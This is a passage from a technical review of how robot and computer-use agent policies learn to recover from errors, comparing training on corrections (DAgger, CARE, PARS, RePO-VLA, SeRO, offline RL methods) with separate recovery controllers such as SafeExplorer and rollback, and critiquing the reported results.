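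Ross and colleagues also compared corrections with further successes early on. In a racing game, they gave DAgger and plain copying equal amounts of data, about 1,000 examples per lap. Plain copying did not improve as the expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copying policy often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get away.

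DAgger needs an expert who can label states that the learner has reached, and the trainer has to let an unfinished policy control the robot. Labelling is easy when the expert is a program, as in the Mario test, but tedious when a person has to do it thousands of times. DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs the expert only during the demonstrations. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, describe DART as adding disturbances to the expert's actions so that the recording includes the expert's corrections. The disturbances still have to lead to the kinds of states that the learner's mistakes would.

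### A test with equal amounts of data

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues compared recoveries with successes on computer tasks. They split their linked tasks into 377 for training and 100 for testing. Each task came with a reference run that gave the correct value at every step, so they could find the decisive error in a failed run by comparing the two. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes and replayed the failed run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error.

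Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model Hu and colleagues wanted to train, then tried to finish the task with a hint. The first hint identified the mistaken step, the second added the observation that contradicted it, and the third also listed the affected data. The model had up to eight attempts with each hint. If all 24 failed, a stronger model got one attempt. The researchers kept the first attempt that passed an automatic check of the finished task, and removed the hint from the example.

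This produced 8,577 examples, each containing a faulty history and a verified recovery. The model was trained to predict only the recovery. The mistake appeared only as context, so the model was not trained to repeat it.

For the control, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same number of tokens, taken from successful runs of the same training tasks. They then restarted both fine-tuned copies and the original model from the original's failures on the test tasks.

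Their main measure is the *error-awareness rate*, the share of runs in which the agent, without being warned, recognises in its reasoning that something went wrong before it took over. Another language model judges this from the agent's first few passages of reasoning. The agent doesn't have to identify the exact error, but general caution doesn't count. Hu and colleagues also measured the share of the task's requirements that the agent met, and how often it completed the whole task, again within three attempts.

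The table gives the results in per cent. The first three columns are averages over the six restart points, and the last two show how often the models completed two sets of tasks from a clean start.

| Added training data | Error recognised | Requirements met | Task completed | Clean start, MyPCBench | Clean start, Odysseys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successes | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
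| Recoveries | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Examples of recovery led to larger gains than further examples of success on every measure. The success examples improved error recognition about a quarter as much and requirements met about half as much, so some of the benefit came from additional training of any kind.

Complete recovery remained rare. When the model started right after the error, training on recoveries raised the completion rate from 1.2 to 4.7 per cent. When started 20 steps after the error, neither the original model nor the trained one completed any task. The jump from 19.9 to 35.2 per cent therefore means that the model became much better at noticing errors but only slightly better at undoing all their consequences.

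Every recovery example and every test state contains an earlier error, so a model that had only learned to treat all earlier work as suspect would also score well on error recognition. The clean-start results are evidence against a crude version of this explanation, because an agent that kept rechecking sound work would be unlikely to complete more tasks. The recovery examples also begin partway through a task, while the control examples run from a clean start. A further control that continued from the middle of faultless runs would show how much this difference affects the results.

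### Clean starts and other agents' failures

Training on failures improved the model's ordinary work here, though one might expect it to do the opposite. Hu and colleagues built their training tasks from MyPCBench tasks, so the gain on that benchmark partly reflects familiar material. But the model also improved by 10.8 points on Odysseys, which uses live websites outside the training environment. Long tasks usually involve some mistakes, so an agent that can repair small errors should finish more of them. Every recovery example also ends with a completed task, so it shows ordinary work as well as a correction.

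Hu and colleagues then had the trained model take over from other agents. Starting right after Kimi-K3's errors, the trained model completed 16.6 per cent of the tasks and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6 per cent, although Kimi-K3 is far better from a clean start. On EvoCUA-32B's failures, the figures were 12.7 and 6.4 per cent. The trained model still led Kimi-K3 when restarted up to 10 steps after the error, but at 20 steps Kimi-K3 led by 23.1 to 15.2 per cent.

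This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. Each of the other agents faced states from its own failures, and selecting states this way lowered policies' scores considerably in RoboRecover. Hu and colleagues did not report how the original Qwen model does in the same states, so their results don't show how much of the lead came from training. They had also run the same agents on the training tasks, so the trained model had probably seen other failures by those agents.

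### Whose mistakes to correct

*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with robot arms. Two pretrained policies, π0 and π0-FAST, learned each simulated task from 150 ordinary demonstrations and 50 short extra recordings for each type of error. The extra recordings showed either further examples of successful stages of the task or corrections. Across five tasks, replacing the successes with corrections raised the average success rate from 31.6 to 40.8 per cent for π0 and from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent for π0-FAST. The policies were tested from the usual start, so corrections again improved ordinary performance.

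Xiao and colleagues chose the errors based on how the policies failed. They ran each task 100 times and measured deviations such as how far the gripper was from the object when it closed. They fitted a probability distribution to the deviations at each stage of the task, sampled from it, and simulated what followed. They then used a motion planner to generate a short demonstration of the correction. For comparison, they also sampled deviations evenly from the same range.

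Their full system adds a monitor, which measures the scene in three dimensions and signals when the policy should make a correction. For three of the tasks, they report results with the monitor for all three kinds of extra recording. The table gives the average success rates as percentages.

| Extra recordings | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successes | 30.3 | 11.0 |
| Corrections of evenly drawn errors | 37.7 | 19.3 |
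| Corrections of errors like the policies' own | 53.3 | 30.0 |

Training on corrections of arbitrary errors helped more than training on further successes, but more than half of the total gain came from choosing errors like those the policies make. The comparison covers only three tasks, and one of them, lifting a pot, accounts for about half of the difference between the last two rows for π0. Still, the ranking is the same for both policies. The effect of the choice of errors is a problem for any method that relies on artificial disturbances, including DART, because the policy may train on corrections it rarely needs.

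The mismatch may be larger for computer-use agents. Hu and colleagues estimate that 84.3 and 71.2 per cent of the errors in two earlier training sets were faulty actions, such as clicks in the wrong place. When their own agents failed, only 19.1 per cent of the decisive errors were faulty actions, while 57.3 per cent were errors of planning or perception. Correcting a bad click immediately gives little practice at finding a wrong assumption made many steps earlier.

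Xiao and colleagues also built FSR-Bench, a test whose errors deliberately differ from those in training. The policies train on corrections of errors sampled evenly, then start the test from failure states based on the observed errors of several policies. Without the monitor, π0 recovered from 38.8 per cent of the easier states, where one correction usually suffices, and from 15.8 per cent of the harder ones, which need several steps or both arms. With the monitor, it recovered from 57.2 and 21.2 per cent. Recovery here means reaching a target specific to each failure, such as regaining a grip, so completing the original task could be harder still.

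### Learning to return without new recordings

Park and Lee's method, PARS (September 2026), needs no expert input beyond the original demonstrations. It applies to policies that plan a sequence of actions at once. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, each plan had 20 steps. During training, PARS adds a small random error to the arm's reading of its own joints and gripper and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged. It then trains the policy to match the demonstration only in the last ten steps of the plan. The first ten have no target, so the policy can use them to return to the demonstrated motion.

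Suppose a demonstrator moves a joint from 10 to 30 degrees, and PARS changes the first reading to 13. Ordinary training with noise would still use the original plan as the target from the first step, whereas PARS requires the joint to be on the demonstrated path only from the eleventh step.

With f(o) for the plan that the policy makes from observation o, õ for the disturbed observation and **a** for the demonstrated actions, the loss is

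$$\ell\big(f(o),\mathbf{a}\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\tilde o)_{11:20},\,\mathbf{a}_{11:20}\big).$$

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning, and λ sets the weight of the second. For a squared loss and small disturbances drawn uniformly between −δ and δ, the second term is on average roughly the usual error plus (δ²/6)‖J‖², where J measures how strongly the last ten steps change when the reading changes. Training therefore makes the end of the plan depend less on where the arm began, so the first ten steps have to compensate for differences in starting position.

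Park and Lee tested PARS on 51 simulated tasks with six kinds of policy. It raised each kind's average success rate by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points. For a transformer policy, the rate rose from 57.4 to 67.7 per cent. Ordinary noise changed the averages by only −3.1 to +3.2 points, so the benefit comes mainly from leaving the first steps free. With PARS, when the arm had strayed, four of the six kinds of policy planned paths that ended closer to the demonstrated positions than they began. The two diffusion policies still moved away from those positions, but less than without it.

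The size of the gain is uncertain because Park and Lee report the best PARS setting for each task, over 50 attempts. If they chose that setting using the same attempts that produced the final score, the best of four equally good settings, each with a true success rate of 60 per cent, would score about 7 points too high by luck alone.

PARS needs no expert because its actions are target positions, which a built-in controller carries out. The designer already knows that the arm can get from a nearby position to the demonstrated path. A walker that chooses its own torques has no such controller, and Simchowitz and colleagues' two systems show that the same demonstrations can then require opposite corrections. PARS also disturbs only the arm's measurements of its own state, so the policy gets no practice with an object that has slipped or fallen over.

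### Recordings that also contain the mistake

A recording of a recovery usually begins with a mistake, and a policy that copies the whole recording learns the mistake too. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, saw how much this can matter when they taught a real two-armed robot to fold a towel. The table gives the robot's success rates in per cent, with and without a person disturbing it once during the task.

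| Training data | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successes only | 40 | 20 |
| Whole recovery recordings added | 0 | not tested |
| Corrections added, mistakes cut off | 40 | 20 |
| Mixed data with four times as many recoveries, no labels | 20 | 20 |
| The same mixed data, with labels | 70 | 70 |

Adding whole recordings, with both the mistakes and the corrections, made the robot fail every time. Liufu and colleagues think the policy learned to treat the mistake as a cue for the correction. But the policy acts only on its current observation and can't remember an earlier mistake, so a simpler explanation is that it copied the faulty actions. Cutting the mistakes from the recordings prevented the harm but didn't improve the robot's performance on this task.

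The labels in the last row let the policy use the mistakes without imitating them. Each moment gets a value between 0 and 1. Successful runs and corrections get 1, and the actions that led to a mistake get 0. A run that fails outright gets

$$v_t=V\,(1-t/T)^3,$$

where V estimates how close the run came to success. Halfway through, its value has already fallen to an eighth of V, so the policy can learn from a sound approach without copying the failure at the end. The value is an extra input to the policy, and in use it is always set to 1.

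On the towel task, the robot succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts with the value set to 1 and in 14 of 30 with the value set to 0. The labels made a difference, but the policy had not completely separated good behaviour from bad.

The paper's headline result, a rise in success rate from 20 to 75 per cent under disturbance, comes from only two tasks, towel folding and pouring water, and required four times the original amount of recovery data. With the original amount, 50 recoveries for each of four tasks, the labelled method reached 30.0 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for training on corrections with the mistakes cut off. Most of these figures come from ten attempts per task. The comparison with successes is also less fair than in the studies by Hu and Xiao, because the policy trained only on successes received no extra data.

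### Knowing which action leads back

When no one has recorded a correction, a trainer can let the policy propose actions and use a *reward model*, a network trained to score them, to pick out the good ones. The reward model then has to score actions that lead back to the task above those that don't. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, tested this on phone tasks. They collected 100 pairs of actions, with both actions in a pair taken by agents from the same state, in most cases right after an error. Twelve agents then tried to finish the task after each action, and the action that led to more successes counted as the better one.

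A reward model trained on UI-Genie, a general dataset of phone use, picked the better action in 52 per cent of the pairs, no better than guessing, although it was right 91.5 per cent of the time on UI-Genie's own test. Its training data contained errors that a program had inserted into correct runs, so training on artificial mistakes seems to work as poorly for reward models as it does for policies. Ranking the actions by how likely a specialised phone agent was to take them worked slightly better, identifying the better action in up to 60 per cent of the pairs.

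Lim and colleagues nevertheless used a model of this kind, which had scored 49 per cent, to train a small agent by reinforcement learning. They kept the number of training samples at 2,400 and varied which states the samples came from. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training states | Clean start | After an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| UI-Genie only | 23.1 | 16.9 |
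| Just after an error only | 18.5 | 30.8 |
| 40% UI-Genie, 35% just after an error, 25% just before it | 27.7 | 26.2 |

Practice just after errors improved recovery even though the reward model could barely rank the actions there. Perhaps the model could still reject clearly useless actions, whereas many of the 100 pairs compared two plausible ones. If there were 65 test cases, as the percentages suggest, recovery improved by six tasks over the untrained agent, and success from a clean start fell by one.

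Lim and colleagues found a small loss from a clean start, whereas Hu and colleagues found a large gain. Hu and colleagues' examples continue from the error to the end of the task, so they include plenty of ordinary work, while Lim and colleagues trained on single decisions. Mixing in other states had a similar effect to including ordinary work. The agent trained on the mixture did better than the untrained agent both from a clean start and after an error.

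## Should a policy learn to recover or be returned to familiar states?

Every remedy so far is meant to make one policy competent in more states. The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged, detect when the agent has left the states the policy handles well, and return it to them. For example, a walker that stumbles would first regain its usual posture by some means other than the policy, and then the policy would resume walking.

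### The case for each strategy

A policy's usual path covers a tiny part of the possible states, but the policy already does well there. If something can bring the system back to any point on that path, the policy can finish the task without being trained to do it from every possible state. The same recovery behavior can also serve several tasks, since a robot that can stand up may then walk, turn or carry a box. If a separate controller handles recovery, engineers can test or replace it without retraining the main policy.

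However, returning to a familiar state first can take longer than recovering directly. When a robot arm drops a cup beside the shelf where it belongs, the quickest fix is to pick it up from there, even if no demonstration had a cup in that spot. A system that switches between behaviours also needs a way to detect when to switch, while a single competent policy does not. And in principle one policy can be best from every state, so a policy can be competent in unfamiliar states without performing worse in familiar ones.

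The two strategies overlap, because whatever brings the system back must also act in unfamiliar states. It needs some source of knowledge about those states, such as geometry, extra practice or a model of the dynamics. A single policy can also learn to return to familiar states. For example, the running robots that Lan and colleagues trained from extra starting states shifted back into their own posture after taking over from an unfamiliar policy.

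### Moving towards denser data

A return is easiest to work out when the robot's actions are simple movements. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, worked with a robot arm that had learned by behaviour cloning and whose actions move its gripper through space. They added a recovery action in four steps:

1. Train an encoder that turns each camera image into a point z in three dimensions, so that moving the gripper by some amount moves the point by the same amount.
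2. Convert the demonstrations into such points and fit a smooth density p(z) to them. The density is high where the demonstrators often had the gripper.
3. While the robot works, compute the direction in which the density rises fastest. Because the points move as the gripper does, this direction is itself a movement that the arm can make.
4. Blend this movement with the action of the cloned policy.

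The combined action is

$$a=w(z)\,\pi(s)+\big(1-w(z)\big)\,\eta\,\nabla p(z),$$

where π(s) is the cloned policy's action, η sets the size of the recovery movement, and the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the density. The cloned policy therefore has most of the control near the demonstrations and less of it further away.

The main task was to pick up a small plastic cylinder and drop it into a larger one, and the policy learned it from 120 demonstrations. The table shows a real robot's success rate on each task, in per cent.

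| Test | Cloned policy | With recovery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pick up and drop | 25 | 55 |
| The same, with training actions delayed by one step | 0 | 50 |
| The same, with the gripper displaced at the start | 10 | 70 |
| Push the cylinder to the target | 20 | 25 |

The recovery action more than doubled the success rate even when nobody disturbed the arm, which suggests that the cloned policy was straying because of its own small errors. Reichlin and colleagues also ran a displacement test, in which they put the cylinder where the cloned policy could complete the task, then moved the gripper in a random direction. With recovery, the arm grasped the cylinder every time. The undisturbed test had only 20 attempts, so its percentages are rough. The five-point gain on the pushing task would be a single attempt in a test of that size.

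The density describes only where the gripper is, and it depends on the first camera image. If the object rolls away, the recovery action still leads towards where the object started. The recovery movement also shrinks to almost nothing far from the data, where the arm needs it most, because a density built from bell curves is almost flat there. Using the logarithm of the density would avoid this.

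### Retraining a robot that has fallen

A fallen walking robot can't move in a straight line to its usual posture, so it has to learn the way back by practice. In *SeRO*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) trained four simulated robots with the SAC algorithm, ending each episode when the robot fell or flipped over. They then started the trained robots lying down or upside down. The table gives the average returns.

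| Robot | Usual start | Fallen or overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 11,896 | −635 |
| Hopper | 3,411 | 758 |
| Walker2d | 4,070 | 576 |
| Ant | 5,555 | 1 |

Next they retrained the robots from these states. A designer would normally have to write a reward for each kind of fall, but SeRO uses the policy's own uncertainty. It runs part of the policy network several times on the same state, each time with a random selection of units switched off. The outputs roughly agree in familiar states and differ widely in unfamiliar ones. SeRO rescales this spread to a number d between 0 and 1, the *uncertainty distance*, and gives the reward

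$$r_t=\begin{cases}\text{task reward} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is familiar},\\[2pt] -\lambda\,d(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where λ is a fixed weight. On the ground, the robot does best by moving to states in which its original policy was more certain. A frozen copy of that policy computes d, so the signal doesn't fade as the robot gets used to lying on the floor.

Learning to get up could overwrite the ability to walk, because both use the same network. SeRO therefore penalises differences between the new and original policies' action probabilities. It multiplies this penalty by 1 − d, so that it is strong in familiar states and weak on the ground, where the robot needs new behaviour.

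With this method, all four robots returned to about their original performance. Kim and colleagues compared them with robots that also practised from fallen states but received different rewards there. Robots that received the ordinary task reward never learned to return to familiar states. The Ant, for example, moved along without turning over. Robots that received no reward until they were back in a familiar state learned more slowly and did not regain their original performance, and the HalfCheetah never got back.

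Practising on the ground was not enough for the comparison robots, which also needed a reward for movements that made progress. Rajeswaran and colleagues changed both the starts and the reward when they taught a walker to get up. The comparison robots' failure suggests that the change of reward was important to that success.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the robots which states counted as familiar. The robots did about as well when they used a threshold on d instead. SeRO combines the two strategies by producing a single policy that both returns to familiar states and runs. But it needs a long period of practice after the robot has fallen, which is much easier to arrange in a simulator than in the field.

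### Learning to return from recordings alone

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. The policy can't try actions during training, so it can't practise returning to familiar states. Researchers have instead simulated deviations by adding small random errors to the recorded states.

*State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called SDC, which trains a policy using altered versions of recorded states. A learned dynamics model predicts where the policy's action would lead from the altered state, and a second model predicts where the recorded behaviour would have led from the original state. Training brings the two predictions closer together while also raising the estimated return.

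Zhang and colleagues tested SDC on a small map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The recordings began in the lower part of the starting area, and the tests began slightly above it. SDC learned to rejoin the recorded routes and did far better than two standard methods, CQL and BEAR, which mainly keep the policy's actions close to the recorded ones. The random errors had to be large enough for the policy to train on unfamiliar states, but small enough that the recorded next state was still close enough to be a useful target.

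Predicting a whole future state is hard when the state has many dimensions. *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) proposes a method called OSR that avoids this by using an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. OSR alters the first state, keeps the recorded next state as the destination, and trains the policy towards the action that the inverse model predicts. The training labels are only approximately right, because the recorded action led to that destination from the original state and might not do so from the altered one.

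Jiang and colleagues imitated pushes by inserting 5, 10 or 20 random actions into the runs of simulated robots. The table shows scores without a push and after the strongest one, on a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Robot | CQL, no push | CQL, pushed | SDC, no push | SDC, pushed | OSR, no push | OSR, pushed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 62.4 | 42.1 | 101.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
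| Walker2d | 98.7 | 52.0 | 105.3 | 95.6 | 114.3 | 110.1 |
| Hopper | 111.0 | 54.4 | 112.9 | 89.2 | 113.1 | 106.1 |

CQL lost between a third and a half of its score, SDC between 9 and 21 per cent, and OSR between 3 and 6 per cent. OSR is built on CQL, so most of the difference between CQL and OSR probably comes from OSR's training on altered states.

SDC and OSR both lead the policy towards the next states in particular recordings, but a robot that someone has knocked off its path may be closer to a different familiar state. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, AAAI 2026) presents a method called DASP that lets the policy head for any familiar state. A learned model predicts the next state and estimates how common such states are in the recordings. The policy gets a bonus for actions that lead to more common states. The bonus stops growing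 above a threshold, because the aim is only to reach states that are familiar enough.

DASP was tested with the same pushes after training on recordings of weaker behaviour. Averaged over the three robots, it scored 95.9 without a push and 77.7 after the strongest one, while a version of OSR with ten value networks scored 91.5 and 78.0. DASP, which has the more flexible target, therefore did better without a push but had no clear advantage after a strong one. None of these push tests begins with the robot on the ground, so they show recovery from stumbles but not from falls.

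### A separate controller that takes over

A separate controller can practise in unfamiliar states while the main policy learns its task. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prevent falls during training. The robot is in a safe region when its height and tilt are close enough to those of a normal upright stance. When the robot leaves this region, the controller takes over until the robot is back inside or has fallen. The region grows during training, so the controller intervenes less and less.

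They trained the controller first, using reinforcement learning without the reward for forward movement. Each episode began in a random posture, which could include unusual joint angles, a low body and a tilt. The controller therefore had the kind of varied starting states that help a single policy, but it only had to learn to stabilise the robot.

The controller's interventions would bias the main policy's learning if the trainer treated all the data alike. A policy gradient assumes that the policy itself chose the recorded actions. Suppose the robot is tipping over and the main policy proposes a lunge, but the controller takes a careful step instead and keeps the robot upright. If the trainer records the lunge alongside the good result, the policy becomes more likely to lunge. Importance weights can't correct this because the controller is deterministic, so it has no probability density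 to put in the ratio.

SafeExplorer leaves the controller's steps out of the policy update but still counts their effect on the return. With 𝒮 for the safe region and R for the return of the whole run, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{S}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This formula is exact. The probability of a run is a product with one factor for each action and one for each change of state. The controller's factors do not depend on the main policy's parameters θ, so they drop out when the logarithm of the product is differentiated with respect to θ.

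J is the combined return of the main policy and the controller, so this gradient does not train the main policy to succeed without the controller. SafeExplorer adds a term that trains the main policy to imitate the controller, but only in successful rescues. The table compares the average number of falls with SafeExplorer and with PPO, which SafeExplorer builds on, for three simulated robots, including the four-legged Go1.

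| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Training the controller |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 |

SafeExplorer also matched or exceeded PPO's final reward. But if all the falls during the controller's training are counted against a single run, the number of falls drops by a factor of only 21 on HalfCheetah, 2.0 on Ant and 2.8 on Go1. The reduction is larger when several runs share a controller, and falls during the controller's training may do less damage if they happen in a simulator or a protective rig.

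With the controller switched off after training, the robots fell 0, 0.12 and 0.39 times per episode respectively. The HalfCheetah had learned to do without the controller, while the Go1 still relied on it. The main results don't include a comparison with one policy that learned both jobs and practised in randomised states as the controller did, so they can't show whether separating the jobs was better.

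### Good marks on designed states can mislead

A trainer designs the randomised starting states, but the main policy determines which states the controller has to handle. On Ant and Go1, the randomised starts never put the robot face down, although it could end up that way in use. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore replayed the controller from the states in which the robot had actually left the safe region. They found that the controller's success rate depends partly on the policy that hands over to it. In one Ant run with SafeExplorer, the controller prevented a fall 91.3 per cent of the time, but in a run without the imitation term, the same controller did so only 70.4 per cent of the time.

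On a fourth robot, Walker2d, one controller made falls more common during training. Daneshmand and colleagues first collected states in which the robot was about to fall, and measured how often each controller could save it. They then used the controllers during training. Training with PPO alone involved 37,954 falls on average. With a controller that had saved the robot in 97 per cent of the earlier tests, there were 9,634 falls, though the reward was a quarter lower. With one that had saved it in 72 per cent, there were 120,080 falls, about three times as many as with no controller.

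That controller probably took over during many wobbles that the main policy could have survived, and then failed often enough to leave the policy little chance to learn. Intervening is worthwhile only if the controller does better than the policy would have from the same state.

### Rolling back and borrowing a correction

Li and colleagues directly compared changing the state with changing the controller in robot-arm tests of π0.5, the policy that recovered most often on LIBERO in their RoboRecover benchmark. In a *rollback*, π0.5 starts 30 steps before the recovery test's usual starting point. In a *correction*, the test starts from the usual state, but another controller acts for the first 30 steps and then hands over to π0.5.

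The correcting controller is a separate copy of π0.5, trained on other policies' successful recoveries in training scenarios where π0.5 recovered less than 40 per cent of the time and some other policy more than 60 per cent. The monitor is a vision-language model fine-tuned on 3,200 runs to tell images before the recovery point from images after it. In runs with the monitor, π0.5 begins alone, and the first alarm triggers the rollback or the correction. The table shows how often π0.5 completed the task, in per cent.

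| Intervention | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 64.4 | not applicable |
| Rollback of 30 steps | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Correction for 30 steps | 71.2 | 75.5 |

Every test begins at or after the point the monitor was trained to flag, so a perfect monitor would raise the alarm at once, and the results would be the same as without it. The extra 3.0 and 4.3 points with the monitor must therefore come from cases in which it raised the alarm late or not at all, or from chance. Perhaps π0.5 could handle some of these states alone and did better when it wasn't interrupted.

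The correction result is the better evidence of recovery, because the system still has to deal with the original mistake. Rollback makes the problem easier by undoing part of it. If the arm knocked over a bottle during those 30 steps, the simulator stands the bottle up again. Li and colleagues therefore keep these results apart from their main ranking.

A real robot arm can retrace its movements, but this won't put the bottle back. Software offers more chances to roll back, because a trainer or user can restore a file, a database or a whole virtual machine from a saved copy. But restoring the copy doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment that has reached another system.

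After going back, the policy may also repeat its mistake. A policy that always responds the same way to the same state would fail again after every rollback unless something else changed. The LIBERO experiment provides little evidence about this risk because few of its test states are known to come from π0.5's own undisturbed failures.

### When returning is the wrong response

Familiarity is an unreliable guide to safety. An arm may reach an object by a new route that works, and returning it to the demonstrated route would then waste time or knock something over. If the recordings came from a clumsy robot that spent most of its time on the floor, a method that favors states common in the recordings could lead it back to the floor, and only the task reward would counteract this. SafeExplorer avoids this problem by measuring distance from an upright stance, but someone has to design a suitable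 measure for each robot.

A poor measure of distance from the upright stance can miss obvious failures. In the first Walker2d experiments, 61 per cent of the falls happened in episodes in which the controller never took over. Once the safe region had grown, a robot whose body dropped never measured as far enough from upright to trigger the controller. In separate tests, the controller itself could save at least 96 per cent of the robots that would otherwise have fallen. After Daneshmand and colleagues rescaled height and tilt by how close each was to its limit for a fall, the same controller produced the large reduction described above.

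Value estimates were also an unreliable sign of failure in the relay experiments. A detector that looks for unusual images would miss computer-use errors that leave the screen looking normal.

Some damage makes it impossible to return to a familiar state. SeRO deals only with states the robot is physically able to recover from, and Li and colleagues excluded irreversible damage when they collected natural failures for RoboRecover. If a robot has broken a leg or spilled a chemical, the system may need a new goal, such as stopping safely or calling for help. To prevent such damage, a controller has to step in before it is clear whether the main policy would have coped, so it will sometimes interrupt the policy unnecessarily.
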